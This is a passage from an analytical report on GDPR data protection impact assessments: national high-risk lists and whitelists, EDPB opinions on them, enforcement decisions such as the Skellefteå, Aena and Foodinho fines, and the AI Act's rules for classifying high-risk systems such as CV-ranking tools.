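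On the other hand, a figure is easy to apply. "Large scale" was one of the criteria in doubt for the employer with the CV-ranking tool, and the employer could have settled it by comparing a figure with the number of applications received last year. A wrong figure in a blacklist also does limited harm, since the general test still applies to processing below it. The risk is that controllers would have treated the figure as a safe harbour, even if the authority repeatedly told them not to.

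Although the EDPB rejected figures elsewhere, in July 2019 it accepted a French whitelist entry limited to employers with fewer than 250 people, which it described as covering processing that is not on a large scale. Such a limit is safer in a whitelist than in a blacklist. An employer above a whitelist limit loses the exemption and goes back to counting criteria, whereas an employer just below a blacklist figure is tempted not to count them. The EDPB did not explain why it treated the two kinds of list differently, and the 250-person limit has the same faults as any other round number.

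### Five lists compared

The authorities adopted their final lists over the following months. France was among the first, with a decision on 11 October 2018 (De Muyter, 2019, *CNIL Issues Decision On Data Processing That Requires DPIA*). Luxembourg amended its first version in response to the EDPB and published its list in March 2019, according to Lexgo's *CNPD releases black list of processing operations*. The table shows how five differently designed lists treat four kinds of processing.

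| List | Form | Employee monitoring | Biometric data | Location data | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, October 2018 | 14 categories, with examples and the criteria each one meets | Constant monitoring of employees' activity | To recognise people, if they include vulnerable people | On a large scale | No entry |
| Germany (private sector), October 2018 | 17 entries, with typical uses and examples | Extensive data on staff behaviour that can serve to evaluate their work, with serious effects | To identify a person, plus another criterion | Extensive data on people's whereabouts | To evaluate people or steer interaction with them |
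| Austria, November 2018 | Two groups of criteria: one from the first is enough, or two from the second | Employees count as vulnerable, a criterion in the second group | An example of new technology, in the first group | A criterion in the second group | An example of new technology, in the first group |
| Ireland, November 2018 | Ten short entries without examples | No separate entry, but one on tracking people's behaviour | To identify a person, plus another criterion | Systematic tracking of location | No separate entry, but one on "algorithmic means" |
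| Poland, June 2019 | 12 categories, with examples by sector; normally two are needed | An example of monitoring | To identify a person or control access | A separate category | No entry |

The EDPB's influence shows most clearly in the columns on biometric and location data. Germany and Poland added biometric data, as the EDPB required. Ireland and Germany copied into the entry the condition that a second criterion must also apply. France met the same demand by building a second criterion into its descriptions, vulnerable people for biometric data and large scale for location data. Ireland kept an entry for the reuse of data for new purposes but restricted it to large-scale use, after the EDPB told it to drop such reuse as a trigger on its own.

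The design of a list affects who can use it. A hospital administrator or a personnel manager in France can find their own sector among the examples fairly quickly. The Irish list fits on one page, but its reader must decide whether a plan amounts to "profiling" or has "significant" effects, the same questions that make the GDPR's own wording difficult. Austria's list is the most precise about combinations and works like a shorter version of the nine criteria in which some count double. Lists of examples take authorities more work to write and go out of date faster.

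The French list is the quickest to apply to the CV-ranking tool, because its category for profiling in human resources includes software that selects job candidates as an example. In Germany, the employer would look at the entry on AI that evaluates people and would have to decide whether its tool counts as AI. In Ireland, it would rely on the entry on profiling or algorithms that produce significant effects. A fair reading would require a DPIA in all three countries, but an employer in Ireland could still argue that the recruiter makes the real decision, which would be pointless in France because of the list's example.

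### How much variety remained

After the review, commentators differed on how alike the lists were. GA-P's *List of data processing operations* (2019), a law firm's note on Spain, calls the Spanish list "very similar" to the French, English, German and Italian ones, and says that most countries had included biometric and genetic data, special categories of data, and new technologies or profiling. In *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues translated the lists of all 27 EU countries and three others in the European Economic Area, broke them down into separate activities, and called the result "fragmented".

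Their table has 106 rows. Poland's list accounts for 31 activities, France's and Greece's for 30 each, Austria's for 28, Germany's for 26 and Ireland's for 21, while Malta's and Sweden's account for only 15 each. These totals include ten conditions that come from the GDPR itself and apply in every country. Without them, Poland has 21 activities and Malta five, so the gap between what the authorities themselves added is proportionally wider than the totals suggest. A list that accounts for more activities is not necessarily longer. Poland's accounts for the most but has only 12 categories, because its categories contain so much.

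The table by Rintamäki and colleagues also shows where the lists agree. Large-scale communication and location data appears on the lists of 22 countries, and employee activities on those of 19. Biometric data appears in 25 of the table's columns and genetic data in 24. This is close to the core that the EDPB had asked for, which suggests that its review made the lists more alike on the points the EDPB chose.

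Outside that core the lists differ widely. Of the 106 activities, 43 appear in only one country's list, including processing by a controller based outside the EU, the assessment of pupils, whistleblower systems and the anonymisation of personal data. Some of this variety comes from the method. One country's combinations of location data with five different criteria take up five rows, and six more rows come from entries on large-scale processing that might lead to a particular harm, such as identity theft. A project on one country's list may also meet two of the nine criteria and so need a DPIA everywhere. But a company cannot know that without checking, so Privacy World's *The CNIL has published its list of processing activities requiring a DPIA* (2018) advised organisations to check "one or several" national lists before starting, especially for cross-border processing.

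The lists of Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany and Greece include the use of AI. The EDPB's review addressed innovative technology in general but did not make AI part of the core. If a supplier sells the same scoring tool in Germany and Poland, its German customers will therefore find AI on their list and its Polish customers will not. The Polish customers can still conclude that they need an impact assessment by applying the criteria on evaluation and vulnerable people, but they have to work this out themselves.

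### Whitelists

Authorities may publish a whitelist but need not, and fewer have done so. The EDPB gave its opinions on the Czech, Spanish and French drafts on 10 July 2019. Under these opinions, a whitelist may contain processing that the authority is certain will "under no circumstances" create a high risk, as well as processing that it considers unlikely to do so. These tests are quite different, and the EDPB did not specify which applies to which entry. A whitelist generally may not exempt the core processing that the EDPB had asked every authority to put on its blacklist.

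The EDPB found most of the drafts too broad. The table gives its main demands, from its 2019 opinions on the draft lists of France (*Opinion 13/2019*), Spain (*Opinion 12/2019*) and the Czech Republic (*Opinion 11/2019*).

| Country | Entry in the draft | What the EDPB recommended |
|---|---|---|
| France | Human resources at employers with fewer than 250 people, without profiling | No change |
| France | Breathalyser tests and tachographs in transport | Keep only legally required tests that stop drivers from driving under the influence; remove tachographs |
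| France | Access control and work schedules, without biometrics | Limit to ordinary physical access control and the calculation of working time, without sensitive data |
| France | Recovery of the controller's own debts | Exclude scoring and debts bought from others; limit to debts between businesses and consumers |
| Spain | Human resources, accounting and social security at small and medium-sized firms | Limit to processing that the law requires |
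| Spain | Processing under an approved code of conduct | Limit to cases where a full DPIA was part of the code |
| Spain | Professional bodies and non-profit associations | Limit to data on members and donors |
| Spain | Processing to protect a person's vital interests | Remove |
| Czech Republic | Accounting, human resources and insurance | Limit to small-scale processing that the law requires |
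| Czech Republic | Direct marketing, including profiling during a single website visit | Exclude sensitive data and the deliberate targeting of vulnerable people |
| Czech Republic | Vehicle cameras that record accidents | Remove |

The EDPB was stricter with the whitelists than with the blacklists because a mistake in a whitelist can do more harm. A mistaken blacklist entry leads to an unnecessary assessment, but an overly broad whitelist entry lets a controller skip an assessment that people needed and cite an official document to justify it.

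Two of the removals follow from positions the EDPB had already taken. It removed "vital interests" from the Spanish draft because this is a legal ground for processing, not a kind of processing, and risk depends on what the controller does with the data. A hospital that relies on vital interests to process unconscious patients' records may be handling sensitive data on a large scale. The EDPB had removed entries on legal bases from the Bulgarian and Italian lists for the same reason. It also removed tachographs, which record a lorry driver's speed and hours, from the French draft. They amount to constant monitoring of an employee, for which France's own blacklist requires a DPIA.

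The EDPB said only that the vehicle cameras in the Czech draft exemption might involve processing likely to pose a high risk. The draft had no limit on the number of vehicles, so it would have exempted a delivery company with 2,000 vans as well as a driver with one dashcam. A narrower entry might have been better than deletion, since a single dashcam hardly resembles a camera network.

In France, a firm with twelve staff can rely on the whitelist entry for employers with fewer than 250 staff, so it does not have to document why it did no DPIA for its payroll, which meets two criteria. JD Supra's *Ten examples of data processing* lists payroll, training, timekeeping without biometrics and staff evaluations among the activities the entry covers. Staff evaluations would normally meet two criteria as well, because they involve evaluating vulnerable people, so the French authority has in effect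 decided that an annual appraisal at a small firm is harmless. The entry excludes profiling, so a tool that automatically scores and ranks applicants' CVs is not exempt, even at a firm of twelve.

The exemption covers only the DPIA. Under Article 32 of the GDPR, the firm must still assess the risks to its payroll file and secure it accordingly. The EDPB encouraged all three authorities to say so in their lists.

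National legislation can exempt more processing from a DPIA than a regulator's whitelist can. activeMind.legal's *Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under Czech law* reports that the Czech Data Protection Act exempts processing that specific legislation obliges a controller to carry out. But the EDPB told the Spanish authority that a legal duty to process data does not by itself remove the need for a DPIA, and that its whitelist entry should cover only cases where a DPIA had already been done. The GDPR sets the same condition in its exemption for processing based on a specific law. A Czech employer can therefore rely on its national statute for an exemption that the EDPB would not let a Spanish regulator grant. The EDPB reviews the authorities' lists but has no equivalent procedure for statutes already in force.

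### Lists from 2018 in 2026

Most of the blacklists date from between October 2018 and the middle of 2019, and there is little sign that authorities have rewritten them since. Poland replaced its August 2018 list in June 2019, but that was the end of the original review. The later opinions in *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, an index of the EDPB's documents, concern whitelists, including France's in April 2020 and a Latvian one in April 2024. An authority that changed its blacklist in a way that affected people in several countries would have to ask the EDPB again, so a major revision should appear in such an index, but smaller or purely local changes would not.

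Some national lists cover newer subjects, but Rintamäki and colleagues found only one entry on digital twins (computer models that mirror a real object or person) and one on neurotechnology. Five lists named AI by 2019 or soon after, and the researchers still counted five when they compared the lists after the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

The Irish list does not mention chatbots, so an employer that introduces one to answer staff questions about sick leave cannot use the list to decide quickly whether a DPIA is needed. The general test still points to a DPIA because the processing involves both health data and employees. As a list ages, controllers increasingly have to rely on the nine criteria and their own judgment, as they did in 2017.

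The procedure gives authorities some reason not to revise their lists. The EDPB can take up to fourteen weeks to review a revision with cross-border effects, and the authority then has two weeks to defend or change its text. But an authority can publish guidance on a new technology immediately, without outside approval. This guidance can be more detailed than a list entry, although the EDPB does not check it against the guidance of other authorities.

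## What regulators and courts did when an assessment was missing or poor

When a controller wrongly decides that it does not need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), regulators often learn of the mistake from a complaint or a news story, after the processing has started. They must then decide in hindsight whether a high risk was likely.

In the better-documented decisions since 2019, regulators rarely needed a national list to decide that a DPIA was required. Most of the cases involved face or fingerprint recognition, the tracking of workers, or online services that children use, and the high risk was fairly obvious. The harder disputes were over whether a document the controller had already written was good enough to count as a DPIA.

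### A camera at the classroom door

Sweden's first GDPR fine went to the municipal board that runs the upper secondary schools in the northern town of Skellefteå. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered a classroom, and software compared their faces with photographs the school had taken in advance. The board said that recording attendance by hand took ten minutes a lesson, or 17,280 hours a year at the school. It kept the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cupboard. Guardians gave explicit consent, and pupils could opt out.

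The board had also written a risk assessment, which listed these precautions and concluded that the sensitive data needed no special assessment. The Swedish authority Datainspektionen, since renamed IMY, disagreed. In *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), it identified four features that called for a DPIA: the camera monitored pupils systematically, the data were sensitive, the children depended on the school, and face recognition was a new technology. These match four of the nine criteria, although the authority cited neither the 2017 guidelines nor a national list on this point. The small class and short trial did not remove the need for a DPIA. The authority still found a serious intrusion into the pupils' privacy, and it treated these facts as mitigating only when it set the fine. It also noted that the GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects.

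The board's document was inadequate because it did not assess the risks to the pupils' rights or explain why face recognition was a proportionate way to take attendance. The board had reasoned that its safeguards made a full assessment unnecessary. The Working Party had tried to rule out that argument in 2017 by telling controllers to count the risk criteria their processing met, regardless of the safeguards they planned.

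The authority also found that the board should have consulted it under Article 36 before the trial. That duty applies when the risk stays high despite the controller's measures, and the board could not show that it had reduced a risk it had never analysed. On this reasoning, a controller that skips the DPIA for clearly high-risk processing will usually breach the consultation duty too.

IMY fined the board 200,000 kronor, or about €20,000 according to its *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The maximum for a Swedish public authority is 10 million kronor. The fine covered the two DPIA breaches, the unlawful use of sensitive data, and the collection of more data than the purpose required. IMY considered the last two more serious but did not divide the fine among the breaches, so the share for the DPIA is unknown. It also warned the board that further use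 of the system would probably break the law. A court upheld the fine in 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

By March 2026, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, had dealt with a similar but larger case. DPO Centre's newsletter *The DPIA* (2026) reports that a university used biometric data to check the attendance of more than 450 trainees per lecture without first doing a DPIA. Both institutions relied on consent, and both authorities rejected it because students could not freely refuse. The same imbalance of power makes students "vulnerable" under the seventh criterion. A controller that relies on consent from people who depend on it should therefore expect regulators to reject the consent and to count those people as vulnerable.

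### How regulators decided that the risk was high

Finland's authority came closest to relying on a published list. In May 2020 it fined the water company Kymen Vesi €16,000 for using vehicle location data to check employees' working hours without a DPIA. According to the EDPB's *Finnish DPA imposed three administrative fines for data protection violations*, a DPIA is necessary, for example, when a controller processes the location data of vulnerable people or uses such data for systematic monitoring. The notice also refers to a decision on the Finnish regulator's website that sets out when location data need a DPIA. Kymen Vesi could have worked out that it needed a DPIA without that decision, because employees count as vulnerable and checking their hours is monitoring, so the processing met two of the nine criteria.

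A few days later, the same authority fined the taxi company Taksi Helsinki €72,000. The company had installed cameras that recorded video and sound in its cars without first assessing the risks, according to the EDPB's *Finnish DPA imposes administrative fine for several deficiencies in personal data processing* (2020). The authority also criticised the company's customer information and records of processing.

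The Italian decision on Foodinho, a food delivery company, is the most useful for employers that use software to allocate work. In June 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined the company €2.6 million over how it managed its riders. The Garante explains in its English text that a DPIA was necessary because the company processed many kinds of data about a large number of people, through a platform that used algorithms to match supply and demand, and because this was "clearly innovative in nature". *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, adds that the Garante considered the riders' location data and the profiling that excluded some of them from work opportunities.

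Food delivery platforms were already well known in 2021, so the Garante did not read "innovative" as "rare". This supports reading the criterion broadly for the employer with the CV-ranking tool, even though the tool's supplier may sell the same software to hundreds of firms. The Garante also gave weight to the loss of work opportunities, and an applicant loses one when the tool ranks them sixth and the recruiter invites five. Both riders and applicants can lose work because of a score they cannot check, so it does not help the employer much that applicants, unlike riders, are not yet working for it.

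In 2019 a German school in Bilbao began recording the working hours of about 100 employees by fingerprint. An employee complained that a card would have been enough, and said that the school had disciplined two people for refusing to use the system. The school had approved a 29-page DPIA the month before the system started, and gave it to the Spanish authority, the AEPD. According to the AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, the school had first concluded that its processing was not among the statutory cases in Article 35(3). It then checked the nine criteria, found that three applied (highly personal data, vulnerable people and innovative use) and carried out the DPIA. The AEPD closed the case without a sanction.

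The school would have been wrong to stop at the first step, even though the statutory cases are easy to read narrowly and 100 employees are arguably not "large scale", because the general test also applied. None of the controllers in these cases avoided a sanction by showing that its processing was on no list. Regulators can always return to the general test, and facial recognition or the tracking of staff meets it so easily that the lack of a list entry would be a poor defence.

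### Assessments that existed and still failed

In November 2025 the AEPD fined Aena, which runs Spain's airports, €10,043,002 for a poor DPIA of its facial recognition for passengers. The fine is Spain's largest for data protection to date. AEPD's *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026), the notice in Spain's official gazette, lists a breach of Article 35 as the only ground. The fixed ceiling for that breach is €10 million, so the AEPD must have relied on the alternative ceiling of 2% of worldwide turnover.

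Passengers could volunteer to register their face at a kiosk, and cameras then recognised them at security and at the boarding gate. Aena ran three pilots between 2019 and June 2022, extended the system to eight airports in October 2023 and stopped it in June 2024. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* gives the fullest account of the dispute, but gets the size and legal basis of the fine wrong. Aena had asked the AEPD for prior consultation twice in 2020 and acknowledged in both requests that the processing was high-risk, so nobody had to argue about whether it met the lists or criteria for high risk.

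The dispute was over the content of the DPIAs. The AEPD objected that Aena had:

- relied only on the AEPD's own software tool for risk analysis;
- not identified which risks still lacked adequate safeguards;
- not said who would review the assessment, or when;
- not shown that it needed facial recognition when less intrusive methods existed.

The last objection was the most important. The AEPD had suggested contactless reading of passengers' identity cards. Aena replied that this would identify people equally well but would not speed up passenger flow as much. The law firm CMS also attributes the fine to Aena's failure to show necessity and proportionality.

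Aena (2025) announced that it would go to court. It argues that it carried out DPIAs before each programme started, that the alleged breach concerns a formal duty, and that the fine is disproportionate because passengers had consented and no data had leaked. It also told the AEPD that expectations for DPIAs had risen between 2019 and 2024 and that the authority should judge Aena's documents by the standards of their time.

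The argument about changing standards is reasonable for details such as review schedules, but weak on the main point, because Article 35(7) has required an assessment of necessity and proportionality since the GDPR began to apply. The word "formal" is also misleading, because the DPIA is where a controller has to compare its plan with less intrusive ones before it starts. If regulators could punish a poor comparison only after a leak, controllers would have little reason to make a good one. Aena's point about the proportionality of its fine is stronger. The company told the authority about its plans and offered passengers an alternative, yet received a far larger fine than a Finnish water company that had assessed nothing. Part of the difference in fines reflects the size of the two companies and the sensitivity of the data.

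Prior consultation also did little to help Aena, because the AEPD treated the requests as proof that the company knew what the law required. The consultations do not appear to have prompted the case, which began with a complaint in March 2023 from a passenger and the foundation Éticas Data Society. Still, the AEPD's reasoning might lead cautious lawyers to advise clients to consult less.

The AEPD also ordered Aena to keep the system switched off until it has done a valid DPIA, as Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million* (2025) reports. The Swedish authority had gone further with the Skellefteå board. It found the use of face recognition itself disproportionate, so a better assessment would not have been enough for the project to continue. Aena can in principle restart its programme and says it wants to do so as soon as possible.

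The AEPD treated Fútbol Club Barcelona similarly. In 2023 the club used face and voice recognition to update its records of about 143,000 members. PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment* and datenschutz notizen's *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona* report that the club's DPIA was inadequate. According to Iusport's *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona*, the AEPD opened the case with a possible fine of up to €6 million, then dropped the charge of unlawfully processing sensitive data and fined the club €500,000 solely for breaching Article 35 with its DPIA.

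A DPIA can also go out of date. In February 2026 the Garante inspected an Amazon warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, after press reports about how the company handled workers' data. It found that Amazon was using a platform there that was introduced after its DPIA of April 2022, though the company could not say exactly when. Under the GDPR Amazon should have reviewed the DPIA when the risk changed, and it is hard to see how it could have done that on time if it does not know when the platform was introduced. The inspection ended on 12 February, and the Garante's *Press Room* lists under 24 February an order to Amazon to stop keeping records of workers' personal data. An order to stop can evidently come much faster than a fine and so protect the people affected sooner. In the Aena case, the fine came more than two and a half years after the complaint.

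### Chatbots and services that children use

Regulators have also applied Article 35 to generative AI, though mostly as one charge among several. On 3 July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies €158,000 over Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000* lists breaches of eight articles, including Article 35(1). The OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026) gives the main failings as weak safeguards for minors, insufficient age checks and late compliance with EU requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened investigation into Character Technologies over alleged GDPR violations* lists Article 35(1) among the alleged breaches when the Garante opened the case on 7 November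 2024. The final decision kept the DPIA charge but not the one about people's right to object.

In April 2025 the Garante had fined the company behind Replika, another companion chatbot, €5 million, about thirty times as much. The EDPB's *AI* notice on that decision lists breaches of the rules on legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and data protection by design, but not of Article 35. The chatbots are similar, so the gap between the fines suggests that the DPIA charge had little influence on the size of either. A legal challenge to the Replika decision was pending when the Garante published its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

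The UK's ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million. According to DPO Centre's *The DPIA* (2026), Reddit had not carried out a DPIA of the risks to children before January 2025, relied on users to state their own age, and could not show a lawful basis for processing the data of children under 13.

The two failures are probably connected. Children count as vulnerable, so their presence meets the seventh of the nine criteria, and a site with many users already meets the criterion of scale. A company that accepts whatever age its users type in can avoid finding out how many are children and assume that few are, but the ICO's decision makes this risky.

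A DPIA can also help a regulator before a product launches. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies, reviewed OpenAI's DPIA for ChatGPT Agent before its EU launch, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The same regulator's inquiry into X over the training of its Grok models covers lawfulness, purpose limitation and transparency. In that inquiry, as in the Replika case, whether the company may use the data at all comes before the quality of its risk assessment.

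### One breach among several

The table sets out nine fines in which the regulator found a breach of Article 35 or its British equivalent.

| Controller | Processing | State of the DPIA | Other breaches in the same fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå school board | Face recognition for attendance | Inadequate | Sensitive data, excessive data, no prior consultation | SEK 200,000 |
| Kymen Vesi | Vehicle location data to check working hours | Missing | Disputed | €16,000 |
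| Taksi Helsinki | Video and sound recording in taxis | Missing | Basic principles, legal basis | €72,000 |
| Foodinho | Algorithmic management of riders | Missing | Seven other articles | €2.6 million |
| Mercadona | Face recognition in supermarkets | Breach of Article 35 | Six other articles | €2.52 million |
| Aena | Face recognition at airports | Inadequate | None | €10,043,002 |
| FC Barcelona | Face and voice recognition of members | Inadequate | None | €500,000 |
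| Character Technologies | Companion chatbots | Breach of Article 35(1) | Seven other articles | €158,000 |
| Reddit | Children's data on a discussion site | No DPIA of risks to children before 2025 | Lawful basis for children under 13 | £14.47 million |

Only Aena and FC Barcelona were clearly fined over the DPIA alone. Kymen Vesi may be a third, but summaries of the decision differ. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Kymen Vesi Oy*, an entry in a public database of fines, lists only Article 35, whereas the Finnish law firm Krogerus (2020) reports that the fine also covered data protection by design and by default.

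In the other six cases, the regulator would probably have imposed a fine even if it had found no fault with the DPIA. For example, the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona installed facial recognition in 48 shops to detect people with criminal convictions or restraining orders, and the cameras captured every customer, including children, as well as the staff, according to Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR*. This seems to fit at least two of the three cases in which Article 35(3) requires a DPIA, so Mercadona could hardly have disputed that it needed one. But the main problem was that it had no legal basis for scanning its customers, which a DPIA could not have supplied.

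This pattern arises because a regulator investigating a system asks early on for the DPIA, which should describe the processing and the reasons for it. If the controller has none, the regulator adds an Article 35 charge with little extra work. A missing DPIA also suggests that nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the other breaches. A DPIA would have required the Skellefteå board, for instance, to consider whether a teacher with a list of names could do the same job.

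Fines are not proportional to the number of people affected. The school board in Skellefteå, Sweden, paid about €900 per pupil, while FC Barcelona paid about €3.50 per member. Regulators also consider the size of the organisation, the kind of data, the duration and whether the controller acted intentionally. The Swedish authority treated the school board's wish to save time as evidence that the board had acted deliberately, not as a mitigating factor.

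### What a database of fines can and cannot show

The GDPR Enforcement Tracker listed 3,042 fines when it recorded these cases. Its entry *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* ranks Aena's fine 43rd. Kymen Vesi's €16,000 fine ranks 1,145th, so more than 60% of the listed fines were no larger. ISMS Forum's *Informe de Sanciones en RGPD* (2026), a report by a Spanish association of security professionals, puts the average fine in 2025 above €1.45 million and the total since 2018 above €7.1 billion. A small number of very large fines account for most of that money.

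For a small firm, the typical fine is the better guide. Suppose a DPIA would cost €5,000 in staff time and advice (an invented figure) and the fine for skipping it would be €16,000. A firm that cared only about money would do the DPIA only if it thought the chance of a fine was above 31%, and few firms face a chance anywhere near that high. The calculation changes if the regulator can also stop the processing. Aena lost the use of a system in eight airports, and losing a system it depends on may cost a business more than a fine of this size.

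The tracker is less helpful for counting DPIA cases. Each entry lists the articles the regulator quoted but assigns the fine to a single type of violation. The fines on Mercadona and the Skellefteå board appear under "insufficient legal basis". Aena's appears under non-compliance with general principles, although Article 35 was the only provision the AEPD found it had breached. Counting by type would miss all three. Counting by article would find them, but it would treat Foodinho's €2.6 million fine, which covers eight articles, the same way as Aena's €10 million fine, which covers one.

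The database also reflects how active each authority is. Spain accounts for 1,071 of 3,042 fines, or 35%, and Italy for 543 of 3,059, or 18%, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho s.r.l*. Together they account for more than half of the listed fines, while Finland has 27 and Sweden 46. A low number may mean good compliance, a cautious regulator or unpublished decisions. Even in Spain, only the larger cases attract much attention. BDO's *AEPD 2025*, an analysis of the Spanish authority's annual report, counts 325 cases that ended in a fine in 2025, twelve of them over €1 million.

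The amounts are not final either. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) warns that some authorities may impose fines confidentially and that controllers have successfully appealed fines in most jurisdictions. ISMS Forum's totals don't account for appeals or reductions. The Skellefteå fine has survived a court challenge. Aena plans to appeal, which could lower or remove the largest fine imposed for a DPIA failure alone. If the Spanish courts accept that the duty to carry out a DPIA is merely formal, other authorities may become reluctant to impose large fines unless they can also prove another breach.

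The cases also came to light in ways that make visible technology more likely to be investigated. The Swedish and Italian authorities opened the Skellefteå and Amazon cases after media reports, and the Aena and Bilbao cases began with complaints. Pupils notice a camera at the classroom door and employees notice a fingerprint reader, but a job applicant does not see the score that ranks their CV 60th and has little reason to ask whether the employer did a DPIA. An employer that did not assess a CV-ranking tool because its national list did not mention such tools could therefore use it for years without appearing in the database.

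## How the AI Act's list of high-risk uses works

Under the AI Act, the supplier of a CV-ranking tool must decide whether it is high-risk before selling it. That decision applies to every employer that buys the tool, though each employer must carry out the data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

Under Article 6 of the Act, the supplier checks the product laws, Annex III and the filter in turn. The main guide to these checks is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. This was fifteen weeks after the 2 February deadline given in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

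The European Commission does not appear to have published the final guidelines by early December 2026. *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, mentions no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the rules apply. The Commission acknowledges that the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The regulators that check classifications will probably still start from the guidelines.

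The Act covers only AI systems, meaning systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. An online form that rejects every applicant without a driving licence probably falls outside the Act, because it follows a rule that a person wrote.

### Products with a safety component

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product requires a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale.

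The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus on AI, narrowed the first condition. The Act already treated a part as a safety component if it fulfilled a "safety function" or if its failure endangered people or property, but it did not define a safety function. Now a part has one only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only convenience, user assistance, efficiency, automation or quality control in ways unrelated to safety.

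In a lift, software that detects a person in the doorway and holds the doors open is a safety component. Software that predicts demand and sends cars to busy floors is not a safety component if a fault would only make people wait, but Article 6(1b) makes it one if a fault could also move the car while the doors are open. The provider of an efficiency tool must therefore still ask what happens when the tool fails, so the new definition narrows the category less than it appears to.

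The Omnibus also limits the second condition, so a wireless device no longer meets it if the device needs an outside check only because of its use of the radio spectrum. Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product, and according to the recitals, a high-risk classification does not remove this choice. A product can therefore be high-risk even if no outside body ever examines it. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft guidelines interpret the second condition broadly and so cover substantially more AI systems.

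Legislators have moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. An AI system that stops an industrial press when a hand comes near is still high-risk, but most of its manufacturer's duties will come from the machinery rules. The product laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and eight other groups of products remain fully linked to the AI Act. Legislators adopted these changes seven weeks after the draft guidelines came out, so the Commission may have to revise the guidelines' chapter on products.

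### The 25 entries of Annex III

The CV-ranking tool is not part of a regulated product, so its class depends on Article 6(2) and Annex III. Annex III lists 25 specific uses in eight areas.

| Area | Entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
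| Education | 4 | Admission, marking, choosing the right level, detecting cheating |
| Employment | 2 | Recruitment and selection, management of people at work |
| Essential services | 4 | Public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | 5 | Lie detectors, reliability of evidence, risk of reoffending and similar uses |
| Migration | 4 | Lie detectors, risk assessment of travellers, visa and asylum applications, identification |
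| Justice and democracy | 2 | Assistance to judges, influence on elections |

A system in one of these areas is not high-risk unless it also matches an entry. Under the draft, a tool that looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts matches no entry, because it is not used to choose people. A system that answers new employees' questions about company policy also matches none, as long as it does not affect their access to work, monitor them or feed into their appraisals.

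The European Commission interprets the entries broadly. Point 4(a) mentions targeted job adverts, the analysis and filtering of applications, and the evaluation of candidates, but the Commission treats these as examples of recruitment and selection. It therefore also counts tools that search social media for candidates, background checks on applicants, and a platform that ranks self-employed workers for consumers who need a job done. An evaluation is covered if it "appreciably influences the decision-making process", even when it does not decide who gets the job.

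### Intended purpose and the general-purpose assistant

Whether a system matches an entry depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A system can therefore be high-risk before anybody has used it. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose, even if the provider could foresee it. If an employer buys a spelling checker and rejects applicants who make more than three mistakes, the maker of the checker has not supplied a high-risk system.

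Chat assistants are harder to classify because their makers sell them for almost any purpose. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of the intended purpose and the system is high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. For example, an office assistant would be high-risk if its terms forbid hiring decisions but its website shows it comparing five CVs.

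This interpretation stretches the definition. The Act bases the intended purpose on what the provider specifies and treats merely foreseeable uses separately, whereas the Commission infers a purpose from what the provider leaves out. But the literal reading has worse results, because a provider could avoid every high-risk duty by never mentioning recruitment, even while thousands of employers used its assistant to rank applicants. A court could adopt either reading, and until one rules, providers would be unwise to rely on the literal one.

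If the provider of an AI office assistant clearly and consistently excludes recruitment, an employer that uses the assistant to rank applicants may change its intended purpose under Article 25(1) and so become the provider of a high-risk system. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help the new one with documentation and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A firm of twelve people that pastes thirty CVs into the assistant could therefore take on a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's documentation.

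### Recruiters who can overrule the tool

Having a recruiter make the final decision does not stop the CV-ranking tool from matching an entry on the AI Act's list. The European Commission explains that this is because human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a provider sells a system. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an employer could argue that the tool makes no decisions because the recruiter does.

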